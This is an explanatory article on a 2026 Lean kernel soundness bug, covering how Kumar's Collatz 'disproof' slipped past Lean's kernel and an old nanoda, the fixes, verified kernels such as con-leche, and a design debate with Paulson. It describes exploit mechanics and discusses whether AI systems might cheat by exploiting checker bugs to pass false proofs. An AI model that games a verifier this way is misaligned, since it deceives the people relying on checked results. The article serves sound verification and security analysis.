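The first fix, #14577, closed the gap directly by making the kernel type-check the whole expression `L (E w) b`, including `b`, instead of relying on the copy alone. The kernel now detects that `w` is not a `C` and rejects the definition. The Lean Language Reference lists this change as the repair in version 4.32.2.

While the developers were discussing it, Arthur Adjedj raised an example that would still get through. It depends on the distinction between a parameter, which stays fixed throughout a definition, and an index, which may vary. In a type of lists that records each list's length, the length is an index, because a list's tail is one element shorter than the list itself.

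Lean already enforced this strictly for ordinary recursion. In February 2026, a user named IntGrah reported that Lean had rejected a definition whose parameters looked consistent. IntGrah and Breitner (2026) traced the error to a convenience feature that had changed a parameter's type, and Breitner explained that parameters have to match syntactically, even if they amount to the same thing.

Adjedj's example changes a parameter inside a nested type, where the kernel did not enforce the rule. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"* preserves it. The type `E` again has a parameter `w` of type `W`, and the constructor is

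```
E.mk : (w : W) → L (E ⟨false⟩) → E w
```

The constructor builds a value of `E w`, but inside `L` it uses `E ⟨false⟩`, where `⟨false⟩` is one particular value of `W`. This time `L` takes only a type. The first fix doesn't reject this, because `⟨false⟩` is a valid `W` and so every part of the expression has the right type. But a parameter should be the same everywhere in the definition, and here the constant `⟨false⟩` appears in place of `w`.

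Such a definition would be dangerous in proofs by induction. To prove a statement about every tree, one proves it for a node, assuming it holds for the node's children. Lean derives this induction principle for each inductive type from the type's constructors, according to the Lean Language Reference. If the parts of an `E w` belonged to `E ⟨false⟩`, the assumption would be about the wrong type.

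Nobody has derived False from the example, and the Arena explains why it looks harmless. `L` stores no value of the type it receives, so its parameter is a phantom and an induction has no parts to reach. For every `w`, the type `E w` has just one value. Changing `L` to store a value of the type it receives gives the auxiliary copy a field of type `E ⟨false⟩`, and the kernel's older checks reject it.

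The Lean FRO tightened the kernel anyway with the second fix, #14582, which checks that the parameters of a nested occurrence stay the same. This rules out a whole class of odd definitions without waiting for someone to find a harmful one.

Not all the other checkers have followed. In the late-November results, 17 of the Arena's 36 checkers, including the official kernel, rejected Adjedj's example. Another 17, including nanoda and lean4lean, accepted it, and two declined to process it. The Arena allows either answer because it is not settled which is right. It requires checkers to reject the actual exploit, and 31 did. Four declined or ran out of time, and only metalean-fast still accepted it.

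### How the same expression got past nanoda

Nanoda never had the bug in nested types. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* describes it as an independent program with a different implementation approach. Nanoda did type-check `b`, but the week-old version used with Kumar's repository accepted it because of a separate omission in how it handled projections.

To work out the type of a projection, a checker finds the type of the value, confirms that it is the structure named in the projection, and looks up the type of the field at that position. The lookup requires information about how each structure is built, which came up when Gadgil and Ullrich (2023) discussed what a new checker has to implement.

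According to de Moura, the old nanoda did not verify the type name in a projection. If the expression named `C` and the value belonged to `W`, nanoda did not compare the two. It therefore found no error when it examined `b`.

Neither omission alone would have let the proof through both programs. If Kumar's proof had put text in the position of `b`, as in `Labelled Tree "five"`, Lean's kernel would have skipped it, but nanoda would have rejected it. Nanoda might have accepted the mismatched projection in an ordinary theorem, outside any phantom parameter, but Lean's kernel would have type-checked it and rejected it.

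One proof could exploit both gaps because Lean's kernel would have skipped any expression in the position of `b`. The choice of `b` could therefore depend entirely on what the old nanoda would accept.

| Checker | Does it type-check `b`? | Does it compare the structure named in a projection with the value's type? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel before the fix | No | Yes | Accepts |
| Week-old nanoda | Yes | No | Accepts |
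| Lean's kernel after the fix | Yes | Yes | Rejects |
| Up-to-date nanoda | Yes | Yes | Rejects |

VulnCheck explains the third column differently. It states in its advisory that Lean's own kernel does not verify that the structure named in a projection matches the value, which is the fault de Moura attributes to nanoda. De Moura's version is more convincing, because the first fix only made the kernel type-check the nested expression, and that was enough for it to reject the exploit. If the kernel's type checker had been unable to recognise a mismatched projection, checking `b` would have changed nothing. VulnCheck is right that the kernel failed to verify this particular projection, but that was because the kernel never examined `b`.

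The Lean Language Reference warns that someone could write a proof that exploits the Lean bug together with an unrelated bug in an external checker. Kumar's proof used a flaw in nanoda, but the same approach might have worked against any other checker with a soundness bug, provided that an expression triggering that bug could fit in the position of `b`. The release note therefore advises people who check potentially malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

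### Why Comparator gave no protection

Comparator guards against untrustworthy authors mainly by keeping their code away from the kernel that checks the proof. Thomas describes the file that leaves the sandbox as inert, because it contains no code that could run. A separate process reads the file and checks the proof.

This separation had worked a week earlier. Hulin's bug, which Lean's developers fixed on 22 July, also let a malicious metaprogram make the kernel accept False, but only if the metaprogram ran in the same process as the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) therefore reports that Comparator was not affected.

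The Collatz exploit used a metaprogram only to construct a definition that the elaborator would have rejected. That definition could then pass through the export file like any other, and the kernel that read the file had the same missing check. The exploit therefore did not need to run anything near the kernel. The Arena's test confirms this. It consists only of an exported file of about 59 kilobytes, which an older official kernel, version 4.28.0, accepted without running any metaprogram.

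Comparator's remaining checks could not detect the exploit. An exploit of this kind can leave the theorem's statement unchanged from the challenge, because the malformed type appears only in the proof, and the proof of False used no axioms. Rejecting the proof therefore depended on Lean's kernel.

The Lean documentation for Comparator lists nanoda as an optional additional check. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. With a copy from before the projection fix, both kernels would have accepted it, and the false theorem would have passed every available check.

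### Why lean4lean shared the kernel's bug

The third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel. De Moura describes lean4lean's code for inductive types as a port of the official code, meaning that Carneiro followed the original step by step in another language rather than working it out afresh. The port therefore lacked the same check.

Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* states that the program derives directly from the C++ kernel, probably shares some of its bugs, and is "not really an independent implementation". Porting also lets lean4lean inherit the methods that make the official kernel fast. But for someone who saw both checkers accept a proof in July 2026, their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a single mistake was enough to get a false proof past both. Getting one past the official kernel and nanoda took two mistakes.

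Besides rechecking proofs, Carneiro's lean4lean project aims to prove, in Lean, that its checker follows Lean's rules. De Moura argues that completing this work would have exposed the bug. This is plausible, because the proof would have to show that every definition the checker accepts has the correct types throughout. For a type like `E`, that includes showing that `b` has the right type. No step in the program had established this, so whoever was writing the proof would have got stuck there.

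The work had not reached nested inductive types when Kumar published his repository. Thomas lists them among the last areas of lean4lean left to formalise, and adds that they are still a subject of research in type theory. The current version of lean4lean rejects the exploit.

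## How was the flaw exposed, and how did Kumar and Lean's developers respond?

Kumar posted his repository on Saturday, 25 July 2026. Kiran Gopinathan then reduced the Collatz "disproof" to a short proof of False and reported it as a bug. Lean's developers released a repaired kernel on Tuesday, 28 July.

### Gopinathan's report

Gopinathan is a research scientist at the Basis Research Institute, where she works on AI and programming languages. Her academic research was on proof maintenance, which means keeping formal proofs about software valid as the software changes. She has also co-written a paper on generating security exploits automatically. This work prepared her well to analyze a proof that exploits a flaw in its own checker.

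Kumar's theorem was awkward to report as a bug because the Collatz conjecture is still open, so anyone who complained about the theorem would also have had to explain what was wrong with the proof. A proof of False is evidence of a fault without any such explanation.

Programmers usually reduce a failing example by deleting one piece at a time and restoring any piece the failure depends on. The exploit did not depend on the Collatz rule, so everything about the rule could be deleted. The reduced example needed only the malformed data type and the few definitions used to derive False from it.

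Gopinathan filed the result on 28 July as issue #14576. According to de Moura, the developers pushed a fix one hour later. Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements before the team merged it into Lean, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day.

Existing Lean projects did not get the fix automatically when it was released. A project normally records which version of Lean it uses, so it keeps the old kernel until someone changes that setting. The delay mattered mainly to people who check proofs from strangers or AI systems.

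### Did anyone believe the disproof?

Neither de Moura nor Paulson mentions anyone who did. Max, one of the two specialists who later bet on whether a false Lean proof would fool experts, writes that anyone who reviewed Kumar's proof, including Anthropic's model Claude, could tell that it was cheating.

Max is more believable here because he had a reason to play this down. He is betting that a false proof will soon get past expert reviewers, and the Collatz proof would have been a useful precedent if it had fooled a few. But he does not say how many people looked at it, how long they took, or what they asked Claude. A model can spot a cheat more easily when asked whether a proof cheats than when asked to summarise a repository, because the first question already suggests cheating.

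Gopinathan must have suspected the proof before she started reducing it, and she finished the reduction three days after the proof was posted, so detection took at most three days. The first doubts could have come within minutes. Readers had several clues, including the metaprogram that sent a data type straight to the kernel. Thomas, the other bettor, adds that trying to inspect the malformed type in the Lean editor's information panel produces an error.

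News of the flaw spread faster than the explanation. On 30 July, two days after the Lean release note described the bug, Paulson still attributed the story about nested inductive types to rumour and wrote that nanoda had "somehow" missed the error. De Moura cleared up both points in his postmortem on 1 August.

By then people were discussing the bug on Zulip, the chat platform that hosts Lean's main forum, and on X, LinkedIn and Mastodon. Some proposed removing or restricting metaprograms, which de Moura rejected. The news drew little attention elsewhere. On the discussion site Tildes, the only comment in the thread *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* came from skybrian, the user who had posted the link, who wrote "Cool, AI is finding more bugs."

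The bug did more lasting damage to Lean's reputation than to anyone's beliefs about Collatz. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. The following month, a Xena post rejected two opposite reactions that people might have. One was that the papers with Lean code must be correct. The other was that Lean's approval means little, because Lean has had a soundness bug, may have more, and will be used to check proofs from AI systems that cheat. The post linked the second reaction directly to de Moura's account of the Collatz bug.

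### What Kumar knew when he posted

Kumar's side is known mostly through other people. De Moura reports Kumar's view on only one point, the timing of the nanoda bug. This leaves open why Kumar published the repository, whether he expected anyone to believe the proof, and whether he already knew on 25 July that it was invalid.

If Kumar used the bug "cheekily" to launch a company, as Max says, then he knew about it. The stunt would also have made commercial sense, since a business built on Candle, a checker that has been proved correct, benefits when a famous checker without such a proof fails in public.

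The Japanese news site Gigazine reports instead that Kumar was examining the supposed counterexample when he discovered that False was provable. The theorem did not need to name a number, so "counterexample" may just mean the proof that one exists. If this account is right, the disproof came before the discovery of the bug, and Kumar may at first have been as curious about the result as anyone.

The two accounts can both be true, since Gigazine's is about how Kumar found the bug and Max's is about what he did with it afterwards. Kumar could have looked into a proof produced by a model, found a proof of False, and then published the Collatz version because it made a better story. The accounts conflict only if Kumar examined the proof after posting it.

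Lean's release note fits either account. It credits Kumar with discovering the issue and says he "demonstrated" how one proof can exploit separate bugs in two checkers. That wording usually describes a researcher who exposed a weakness on purpose, but it may just be a courtesy, and the note gives no date for the discovery.

The proof's construction is better evidence, at least that this was not an accident. An honest attempt on the Collatz conjecture would be very unlikely to produce by chance a single expression that both checkers wrongly accept. Either Kumar or the model was trying to fool the checkers, but it is impossible to tell which from the proof.

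Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, a blog post of 3 December, makes it less likely that the model exploited the Lean bug on its own initiative. He writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to, only "publicity stunts" in which a person made it look as if the agent was being sneaky. He does not mention Kumar or the Collatz conjecture, so he does not directly call this repository a stunt. But he reviewed the repair and knew the case well, and he evidently does not count it as an AI cheating unprompted.

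If Kumar knew about the bug on 25 July, he left a working exploit in public for three days, and someone else filed the issue. Security researchers often warn developers privately before they publish. De Moura mentions no such warning, and if the developers had received one, they would probably have pushed a fix before Gopinathan's report.

On balance, the evidence suggests that Kumar knew what he was posting, but it is thin, consisting only of one unsourced sentence from Max and a general remark from Breitner.

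### Which company?

The VSF Foundation, established in 2026, lists Kumar as a board member and its formal verification lead. Its co-founder Charles Cooper is the lead maintainer of Vyper, a language for programs that run on a blockchain. The foundation offers grants, fellowships and partnerships to developers who want to use formal verification in security-critical work.

The foundation is a poor match for the company Max describes. Max says the company uses Candle, but the foundation's entry for Kumar mentions CakeML and his work on HOL4, and neither Candle nor the Collatz repository. It would also be odd to call a grant-making foundation a company. Kumar could easily be involved in both, so Max's company remains unidentified.

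### What the Lean FRO changed at once

The release note of 28 July promised to invest in "more hardening, more testing and more independent implementations" of kernels and checkers. Four days later, de Moura's postmortem listed the work the Lean FRO had started.

The developers added the exploit and Adjedj's related example to the Lean Kernel Arena as regression tests, which check whether old bugs have returned.

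Lean's developers also made three changes to harden the kernel's invariants, which are conditions that one part of a program relies on another part to maintain. For example, later proofs rely on every accepted data type being well formed. They also fixed the other kernel mistakes that the OpenAI researcher had found.

The public Comparator website now runs nanoda by default, which is the change most relevant to Kumar's proof. The Lean FRO also began tracking nanoda daily so its tools pick up new fixes quickly. If both changes had been in place in July, the site would probably have rejected his proof on the first day.

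Daily updates are also risky, because a malicious change to nanoda could reach the official site within a day, before many people had looked at it. An attacker might find it easier to slip in such a change than to discover a new soundness bug. But running an old copy of a checker whose known bugs are public is the more immediate danger, as Kumar's proof had just shown.

The last item was a promise of support for outside experts who look for bugs, write new kernels, or work on the theory behind them. On 24 August de Moura published a second postmortem, about the wider hunt for kernel bugs.

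### A checker that has to justify every step

Fixing individual bugs could not show that none were left. Breitner thought the real remedy was a verified checker, one with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Carneiro had been working towards this for years with lean4lean, but the theory was unfinished, and Breitner wanted something sooner. He was on leave that summer, ahead of the birth of his first child, and said he found it hard not to work.

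On 30 July, two days after the Collatz fix, he asked Claude to build something slightly different. It would be a version of nanoda that justified each step of each proof in set theory, a simpler and better understood system. The idea was to give every Lean expression a meaning as a set. Writing [e] for the set that an expression e stands for, the checker had two main obligations:

- When it replaced e with a simpler expression e′, it had to prove that [e] = [e′].
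- When it decided that e had type t, it had to prove that [e] ∈ [t], in other words that the first set is a member of the second.

This would stop any exploit like the Collatz one. In the usual set-theoretic reading, False stands for the empty set, because it has no proofs. To accept a proof of False, the checker would have to prove that something belongs to the empty set, which is impossible if set theory is consistent. As long as the small component that checked the justifications was sound, a programming mistake could prevent the checker from finishing a justification but could not cause a false one to be accepted.

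After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use. It had to construct and keep large set-theoretic statements and recheck facts that an ordinary checker assumes. For example, before applying a function to an argument, it needed evidence that the function's set really was a function and that the argument belonged to its domain. Breitner abandoned the program but kept one component.

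That component, `lean-inductive-models`, deals with the part of Lean where the Collatz bug had been. It constructs equivalents of complicated inductive types, including nested ones, from a few very basic types, and proves that the equivalents obey the same rules. Breitner announced it on 17 August. He thinks worries about the theory of nested types were exaggerated, and that the danger lay in the fiddly bookkeeping needed to implement them.

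### Verified kernels in Lean itself

By the autumn Breitner had con-leche, a checker that was verified as a whole and did not need to justify each step as it ran. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) calls it the first kernel written in Lean with a proof of its consistency. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False.

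Although con-leche is verified, it is still fast. On all of Mathlib, it executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

The guarantee has two weak points. The official Lean kernel checks the consistency proof, so a bug in the kernel could in principle make it accept a faulty proof. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also make a correct algorithm give a wrong answer. The consistency proof assumes that set theory is consistent, which few mathematicians doubt.

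To guard against compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, then used a verification tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same algorithm. The two programs go through different compilers, so a compiler bug that affects one is very unlikely to affect the other.

Lean 4.35.0 made all this available through a single command, `lake check`, which de Moura described on 15 October. The command exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox with a stripped-down copy of the official kernel. The `--paranoid` option also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, plus a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory. In July, a careful user had to obtain nanoda separately and keep it up to date. De Moura now asks users to write to the Lean FRO if one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it.

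The developers are also simplifying the official kernel. Adjedj is making the changes, while Breitner reviews them and updates con-leche and its proof to match, so that the simplification does not introduce new flaws.

Size is the main remaining obstacle. External checkers work from an exported file, and de Moura says the current method does not scale to the largest AI-written projects. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is about five times as long as Mathlib, and people in the Lean community are proposing libraries of more than a billion. De Moura wants more compact export files and external checkers that can recheck only what has changed.

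Con-leche got a serious public test within weeks. In November, Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Breitner recounts that the people who hurried to check it used con-leche.

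## Does the episode count against large kernels and independent checkers?

Lean's developers responded to the bug by adding more checkers. On 30 July, Paulson argued instead that Lean's kernel does too much, and that a second checker offers poor protection against the mistakes this makes more likely. Later evidence supports his view of the kernel much more than his view of the checkers.

### A kernel that throws its proofs away

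Isabelle, HOL Light and HOL4, the systems he favours, all follow the LCF architecture, named after Stanford LCF, a proof assistant that Robin Milner was working on in 1972. Stanford LCF stored every proof in full, and the proofs soon filled the memory of the laboratory's computer, which could address little more than one megabyte and served dozens of researchers. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) describes Milner's solution in the next version, Edinburgh LCF. The program carried out every step of a proof but stored only the theorem at the end.

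If nobody keeps the proof, something else has to stop the program from announcing theorems it never proved. Milner used the type system of the programming language. In simplified form, an LCF kernel offers the rest of the program an interface like this:

```
type thm
val assume       : formula -> thm
val modus_ponens : thm -> thm -> thm
```

Code outside the kernel can hold values of type `thm` and pass them around, but it can construct one only by calling the kernel's functions, each of which applies one rule of logic. `assume` takes a formula A and returns the trivial theorem that A follows from A. `modus_ponens` takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A", checks that A is the same in both, and returns the theorem "B". A buggy tactic may call these functions in a useless order and fail to prove its goal, but it can't create a `thm` any other way.

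Lean's kernel instead receives a complete proof term, which Lean can store and export to another program. An LCF system produces no certificate for anyone else to check, which is why Paulson conceded in 2022 that "a sceptic must trust this kernel".

### The argument of 30 July

His case against Lean's design runs roughly as follows:

1. Set theory and simple type theory assume very little, and one can derive inductive types, recursive functions and pattern matching from them.
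2. Isabelle and the HOL systems do this outside the kernel, so a mistake in one of these features cannot produce a contradiction.
3. Lean and Rocq (an older proof assistant with a similar type theory, formerly named Coq) put such features inside the kernel, where a mistake can.
4. Systems of this sort also store proof objects, which is his name for proof terms, and these take up a great deal of memory.
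5. The supposed return on that expense is that a second program can recheck the proof. But he knows of no case in which an independent checker detected a soundness error that a kernel had passed, and nanoda missed this one too.

Paulson concludes that people who care most about soundness should use HOL Light or HOL4, or "the ultimate", Candle. He compares proof objects to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't work either and that towing it caused the breakdown.

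He writes that Isabelle, his own system, has had more soundness bugs than HOL Light or HOL4, though still few, and that for all he knows someone will discover a monstrous one tomorrow. Such counts depend on how hard people look. OpenAI used its internal models to search Lean's kernel for bugs that summer, and a system that nobody has searched this way will naturally have fewer known bugs.

### What deriving a data type involves

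Bertrand Russell wrote in 1919 that postulating what we want has "the advantages of theft over honest toil". Paulson applies the phrase to inductive types, which he says Lean postulates and Isabelle constructs.

The even numbers make a small example. Zero is even, and if n is even then so is n + 2. Lean's kernel accepts the two clauses as a definition and adds a matching principle of induction to the logic. A derivation in set theory starts from an operator that applies the clauses once to any set S of numbers:

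F(S) = {0} ∪ {n + 2 : n ∈ S}.

This operator is monotone, meaning that enlarging S never removes anything from F(S). A set S is closed if F(S) ⊆ S, and the even numbers are defined as the intersection of all closed sets. Because F is monotone, this intersection is itself closed, so it contains 0, and it contains n + 2 whenever it contains n. Induction follows without any new axiom. If a property holds for 0, and holds for n + 2 whenever it holds for n, then the set of numbers with that property is closed, so it includes every even number.

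The contradictory type `Bad` from the first section fails this treatment. Its constructor takes a function from `Bad` to False, so the operator would be

G(S) = the set of all functions from S to the empty set.

There is exactly one such function when S is empty and none when S has an element. Enlarging S can therefore shrink G(S), so G is not monotone and the construction fails. Lean's kernel needs a special check to reject `Bad`, and a bug in that check could let `Bad` through. In a derived system, the definition fails because a lemma it needs is false.

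Paulson likens this work to breaking rocks, and recursive functions are even more tedious. Isabelle has automated most of the work, so its users rarely see it. Mistakes in the automation can still cause users problems, such as defining something other than what they meant, but they cannot make False provable.

Kumar's exploit has no direct counterpart in simple type theory. It depended on a data type that took an ordinary value as a parameter, and types in HOL Light can take only other types as parameters.

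### Lean 3 as a test case

Lean's history supports Paulson better than the rumour about nested types he relied on. The previous version, Lean 3, simulated nested and mutual inductive types using plain ones, so its kernel never handled them. Carneiro notes that nobody reported a soundness bug against that kernel in its release history. Lean 4 moved nested types into the kernel for speed, and also added built-in projections and fast arithmetic on large numbers. Soundness bugs entered the kernel during these changes.

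By August 2026, all three additions had been involved in soundness problems. Kumar's proof used a nested type to get past Lean's kernel and a projection to get past the old nanoda. Lean 4.33.1, released on 21 August, then required a newer version of GMP, the library behind the large-number arithmetic, because bugs in older versions could cause incorrect results in corner cases (Lean, 2026).

Lean 3's clean record may be partly luck, since nobody had a 2026 model to search it for bugs. But the pattern still fits the claim that the danger comes from features inside a kernel.

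The episode fits the spare car comparison less well. Lean 3 stored proof terms and had several external checkers, yet it kept nested types out of its kernel. So proof terms do not require a large kernel. Paulson admits he isn't sure why dependent type theories (the family that includes Lean's) cannot derive such features from something more basic. Lean 3 could do so for nested types, at least, but the developers gave that up for performance.

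A weaker version of his point seems right. An LCF system derives a data type, keeps the resulting theorems and discards the steps. Lean stores the steps, and every checker must repeat them, so a shortcut in the kernel saves more work in Lean. Storing proofs therefore gives developers a reason to enlarge the kernel, though they can resist it.

### Two bugs and two processes

The postmortem that de Moura published on 1 August does not mention Paulson, but it answers him on two points.

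Fooling both programs took two unrelated bugs, and Bailey's nanoda no longer had its bug when Kumar posted the proof, so the independent check worked for anyone who had updated nanoda. De Moura advises people to keep using an independent kernel and to keep both programs up to date.

A second checker adds a lot of protection against accidents. If an honest but faulty proof had a one in a thousand chance of slipping past each checker, and the checkers failed independently, it would have a one in a million chance of slipping past both. But an attacker can deliberately search each program for a flaw and then combine the flaws, as in Kumar's proof, so the second checker may only double the work. AI models have made that work much easier.

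De Moura also argues that proof terms let a kernel check a proof in its own process. An LCF kernel's protection exists only inside a running program and depends on the programming language's guarantees holding. HOL Light proofs are programs, so checking a stranger's proof means running the stranger's code alongside the kernel. Lean users can export a proof as plain data and check it with a program that the proof's author never touched. Only days earlier, Hulin's bug had not affected Comparator because Comparator used a separate process.

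A checker written in another language also avoids bugs in Lean's runtime. Lean 4.33.1 fixed one such bug in the 32-bit counters that track how many references point to an object. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, someone could make a counter overflow, corrupt the official kernel's memory and, with more work, obtain a proof of False. The Lean project reports that nanoda, which does not use Lean's runtime, was unaffected.

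Anyone who trusts a proof's author can do without most of this. In 2022 Paulson imagined a contractor who delivers a "verified" operating system, cuts corners and hides the evidence, perhaps by tampering with how formulas appear on the screen. Defending against that would take the full methods of security engineering, which he thought "smacks of paranoia". He was probably right about proofs by colleagues, but the contractor is a fair model of the risk from AI-generated proofs that no human has reviewed.

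### Would restricting metaprograms have helped?

Kumar's proof needed a metaprogram to pass its malformed type to the kernel, and exploiting any of the mistakes that an AI-assisted audit found over the following days also required one. Banning or restricting metaprograms is appealing because a ban would seem to block all such attacks, including those nobody has discovered.

De Moura calls the idea "misguided" because it would make soundness depend on the untrusted elaborator, which attackers can bypass without a metaprogram. The elaborator is also much larger than the kernel, so a ban would greatly increase the amount of code people have to trust.

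A ban would also rule out tactics, which are metaprograms, and almost nobody could write a long proof without them. A milder measure might be worth having, such as a warning whenever a project sends a data type straight to the kernel. The warning would help a human reviewer decide where to look, but it would not make a faulty kernel safe.

Paulson and de Moura agree more than it appears from their posts. Neither wants soundness to depend on code outside the kernel, but they disagree about how much code belongs inside it.

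### What the audits found

Daniel Selsam, the OpenAI researcher behind the audit, wrote an external checker for Lean 3 in 2017. Fixing the mistakes he found in Lean 4's kernel took six further changes, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught every one of those mistakes.

This is the best evidence in favour of independent checkers, and Paulson did not have it when he wrote. An attacker who had found one of these mistakes first might have got an invalid proof past the official kernel, but nanoda would have rejected it.

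The release of 21 August made the picture less comfortable. It fixed two more soundness bugs, and nanoda stopped only one of them.

Selsam, again using OpenAI's models, reported the bug that nanoda stopped. The bug concerned how the kernel checks whether two expressions are equal by computation. The procedure never equates expressions that differ, but it sometimes fails to recognise equal ones. It could therefore confirm that a equals b and b equals c, but not that a equals c. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal and treated any two members of a group as equal. Whether it accepted a and c as equal then depended on which comparisons it had made earlier.

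That inconsistency became exploitable when the kernel generated a recursor, the function that expresses induction for a new data type. The kernel builds the recursor's type and its computation rules in separate passes, which have to agree. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* preserves an exploit in which a comparison succeeds in one pass and fails in the other. As a result, the recursor's type requires a function of four arguments, including an induction hypothesis, but the rule supplies only three. The next argument takes the place of the missing hypothesis. The exploit uses this to build a proposition that the kernel also treats as `Bool`, the type whose two values are true and false. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so true equals false, and a proof of False follows.

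The bug that got past nanoda involved the same principle. Because all proofs of a proposition count as equal, the kernel must not let anyone extract data from one. Otherwise someone could prove "there is a number greater than 2" once with 3 and once with 4, and extracting the numbers would give 3 = 4. So before the kernel allows such a projection, it tests whether the value is a proof. The test computed the type of the value's type and checked whether it was `Prop`, Lean's name for the type of propositions. If the calculation got stuck before reaching an answer, the test returned "not a proposition" instead of an error, and the kernel allowed the extraction.

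Nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the false proof. Lean's developers do not explain why. Perhaps both programmers overlooked the same awkward case, which is easy to do when two people implement the same rules. Lean's developers had to repair the official kernel in two places because another file contained its own copy of the faulty test.

| Flaw | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
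|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked argument in a nested type (July) | Accepted the false proof | Week-old copy accepted it; current copy rejected it | Accepted it |
| Mistakes from Selsam's first audit | Affected | Caught all of them | Not reported |
| Equality that depended on earlier comparisons | Accepted the false proof | Rejected it | Rejected it in the Arena |
| Proposition that the kernel failed to recognise | Accepted the false proof | Accepted it | Unaffected, the developers believe |
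| Overflowing reference counter | Affected | Unaffected | Probably exposed, as it runs on Lean's runtime |

De Moura had defended independent checking by arguing that the July proof required two distinct bugs. The unrecognised proposition shows that a false proof does not always need two. Lean4lean seems to have been the safer choice in that case, even though it is a port and has much less claim to be independent.

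The table lists lean4lean as rejecting the exploit of the equality bug, but that exploit was tuned to the official kernel. Its padding was chosen to make certain hashes collide for the temporary names that kernel generates, so even a small difference in another checker could make it fail. Carneiro describes the same kind of grouping in lean4lean, so a version tuned to lean4lean might have worked there.

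### Rejecting a false proof and discovering a bug

None of this strictly refutes Paulson's fifth premise. Selsam's models found the bugs, and nanoda then rejected the resulting proofs. No one discovered a bug by seeing nanoda reject a proof during normal use.

But such an alarm requires a false proof that the kernel accepts, and until recently almost nobody was producing those. Ordinary Lean source never triggered the July bug and could not have triggered the mistakes from Selsam's audit. However good a second checker is, it will find nothing wrong with honest proofs, even after years of checking them. We would expect Paulson's observation whether or not independent checkers work, so it is little evidence either way. Someone who receives a proof from a stranger wants to know whether the checker would reject a false one, and nanoda would have rejected false proofs that exploited most of the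 bugs in the table.

The closest example to the case Paulson asked for came from the attempt to prove lean4lean correct. Lean stores a short summary with each expression, including a 20-bit number that records how far its unbound variables reach. Carneiro could not prove that the kernel used this number correctly, and traced the problem to what happened when the number grew too large. The program printed an error message and continued with 0, which means "no unbound variables".

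The same thing could happen in the expressions for universe levels, which Lean uses to keep types of types in a hierarchy and so avoid Russell's paradox. If a level variable u was wrapped in about 16.8 million layers of "the maximum of 0 and", its value was still u, but the kernel failed to detect that the expression contained a variable. It therefore treated the expression for u and the one for any other level v as equal, which broke the hierarchy. Carneiro had found the bug through the work of verifying a checker, without anyone submitting a false proof. Running lean4lean on other people's proofs would not have found it.

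### What each remedy would have caught

The Lean FRO's first remedy is more independent kernels. In late November the Lean Kernel Arena's collection contained 97 invalid proofs, and the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean rejected every one. The collection includes the known exploits, so a perfect score shows mainly that developers have fixed those holes. The number of checkers also overstates how many are independent. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"*, that program is a fork of nanoda, so the two are not fully independent. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes another Rust program, written from scratch.

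Running a second checker at least takes little computing time now. Lean Kernel Arena estimates that the fastest checker, nano-lean, needs 63 seconds of processor time for all of Mathlib, against nearly 34 minutes for the official kernel. Another checker, kefir, can check Mathlib in 2.5 GB of memory, which an ordinary laptop can spare. Paulson's complaint about memory still applies to AI-written projects several times the size of Mathlib.

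Any kernel that checked both the nested argument and the projection would have stopped Kumar's proof. More kernels don't catch errors that enter through an axiom. The security company Trail of Bits showed this in September with a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a string function whose compiled code disagreed with its logical definition. For a request for one byte at an enormous position, the definition gave an empty string and the compiled code gave the whole original string. A proof that used both could conclude that an empty string was not empty. The kernel was working correctly, but the proof relied on an extra axiom that treats the results of compiled code as true, and `#print axioms` listed it. Trail of Bits ends by calling for lean4lean and other kernels, which is reasonable advice in general,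 but a second kernel configured to accept that axiom would have accepted the proof.

Verifying lean4lean is a slower remedy, and the part done by July would have missed the bug. Carneiro had proved that the main type-checking functions were correct. He had not yet covered inductive types, projections or the step that adds a new declaration, and Kumar's exploit involved all of these. The theory was also incomplete, because nobody had finished specifying which rules a valid inductive type should add. Carneiro had also found a mistake in his earlier proof that an expression's type is essentially unique, a result he now lists as a conjecture. Breitner's con-leche had a finished proof first.

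Translating complicated types into simpler ones is the closest Lean has come to constructing those types rather than postulating them. Breitner's `lean-inductive-models` does this for types that already exist, and the Lean project reports that it caught both exploits that an OpenAI agent wrote for the equality bug. It was not available in July, but the version in the Arena now rejects Kumar's exploit. The Arena estimates that it takes 36 minutes of processor time on Mathlib, only about 7 per cent more than the official kernel. Performance is therefore a weaker reason to avoid translation, at least for a check that people run once at the end. Lean 3 did the translation while the user was working, when delays are harder to tolerate.

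Candle gives the strongest guarantee, because a proof like Kumar's could not have produced a false theorem there unless Candle's soundness proof or the hardware was at fault. Users still have to trust the kernel of HOL4, where Abrahamsson and colleagues checked the soundness proof. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, the guarantee applies to theorems printed through a special channel that the kernel controls. By default that channel goes to the ordinary terminal output, where a program could also print a fake theorem, so a cautious user would redirect the channel.

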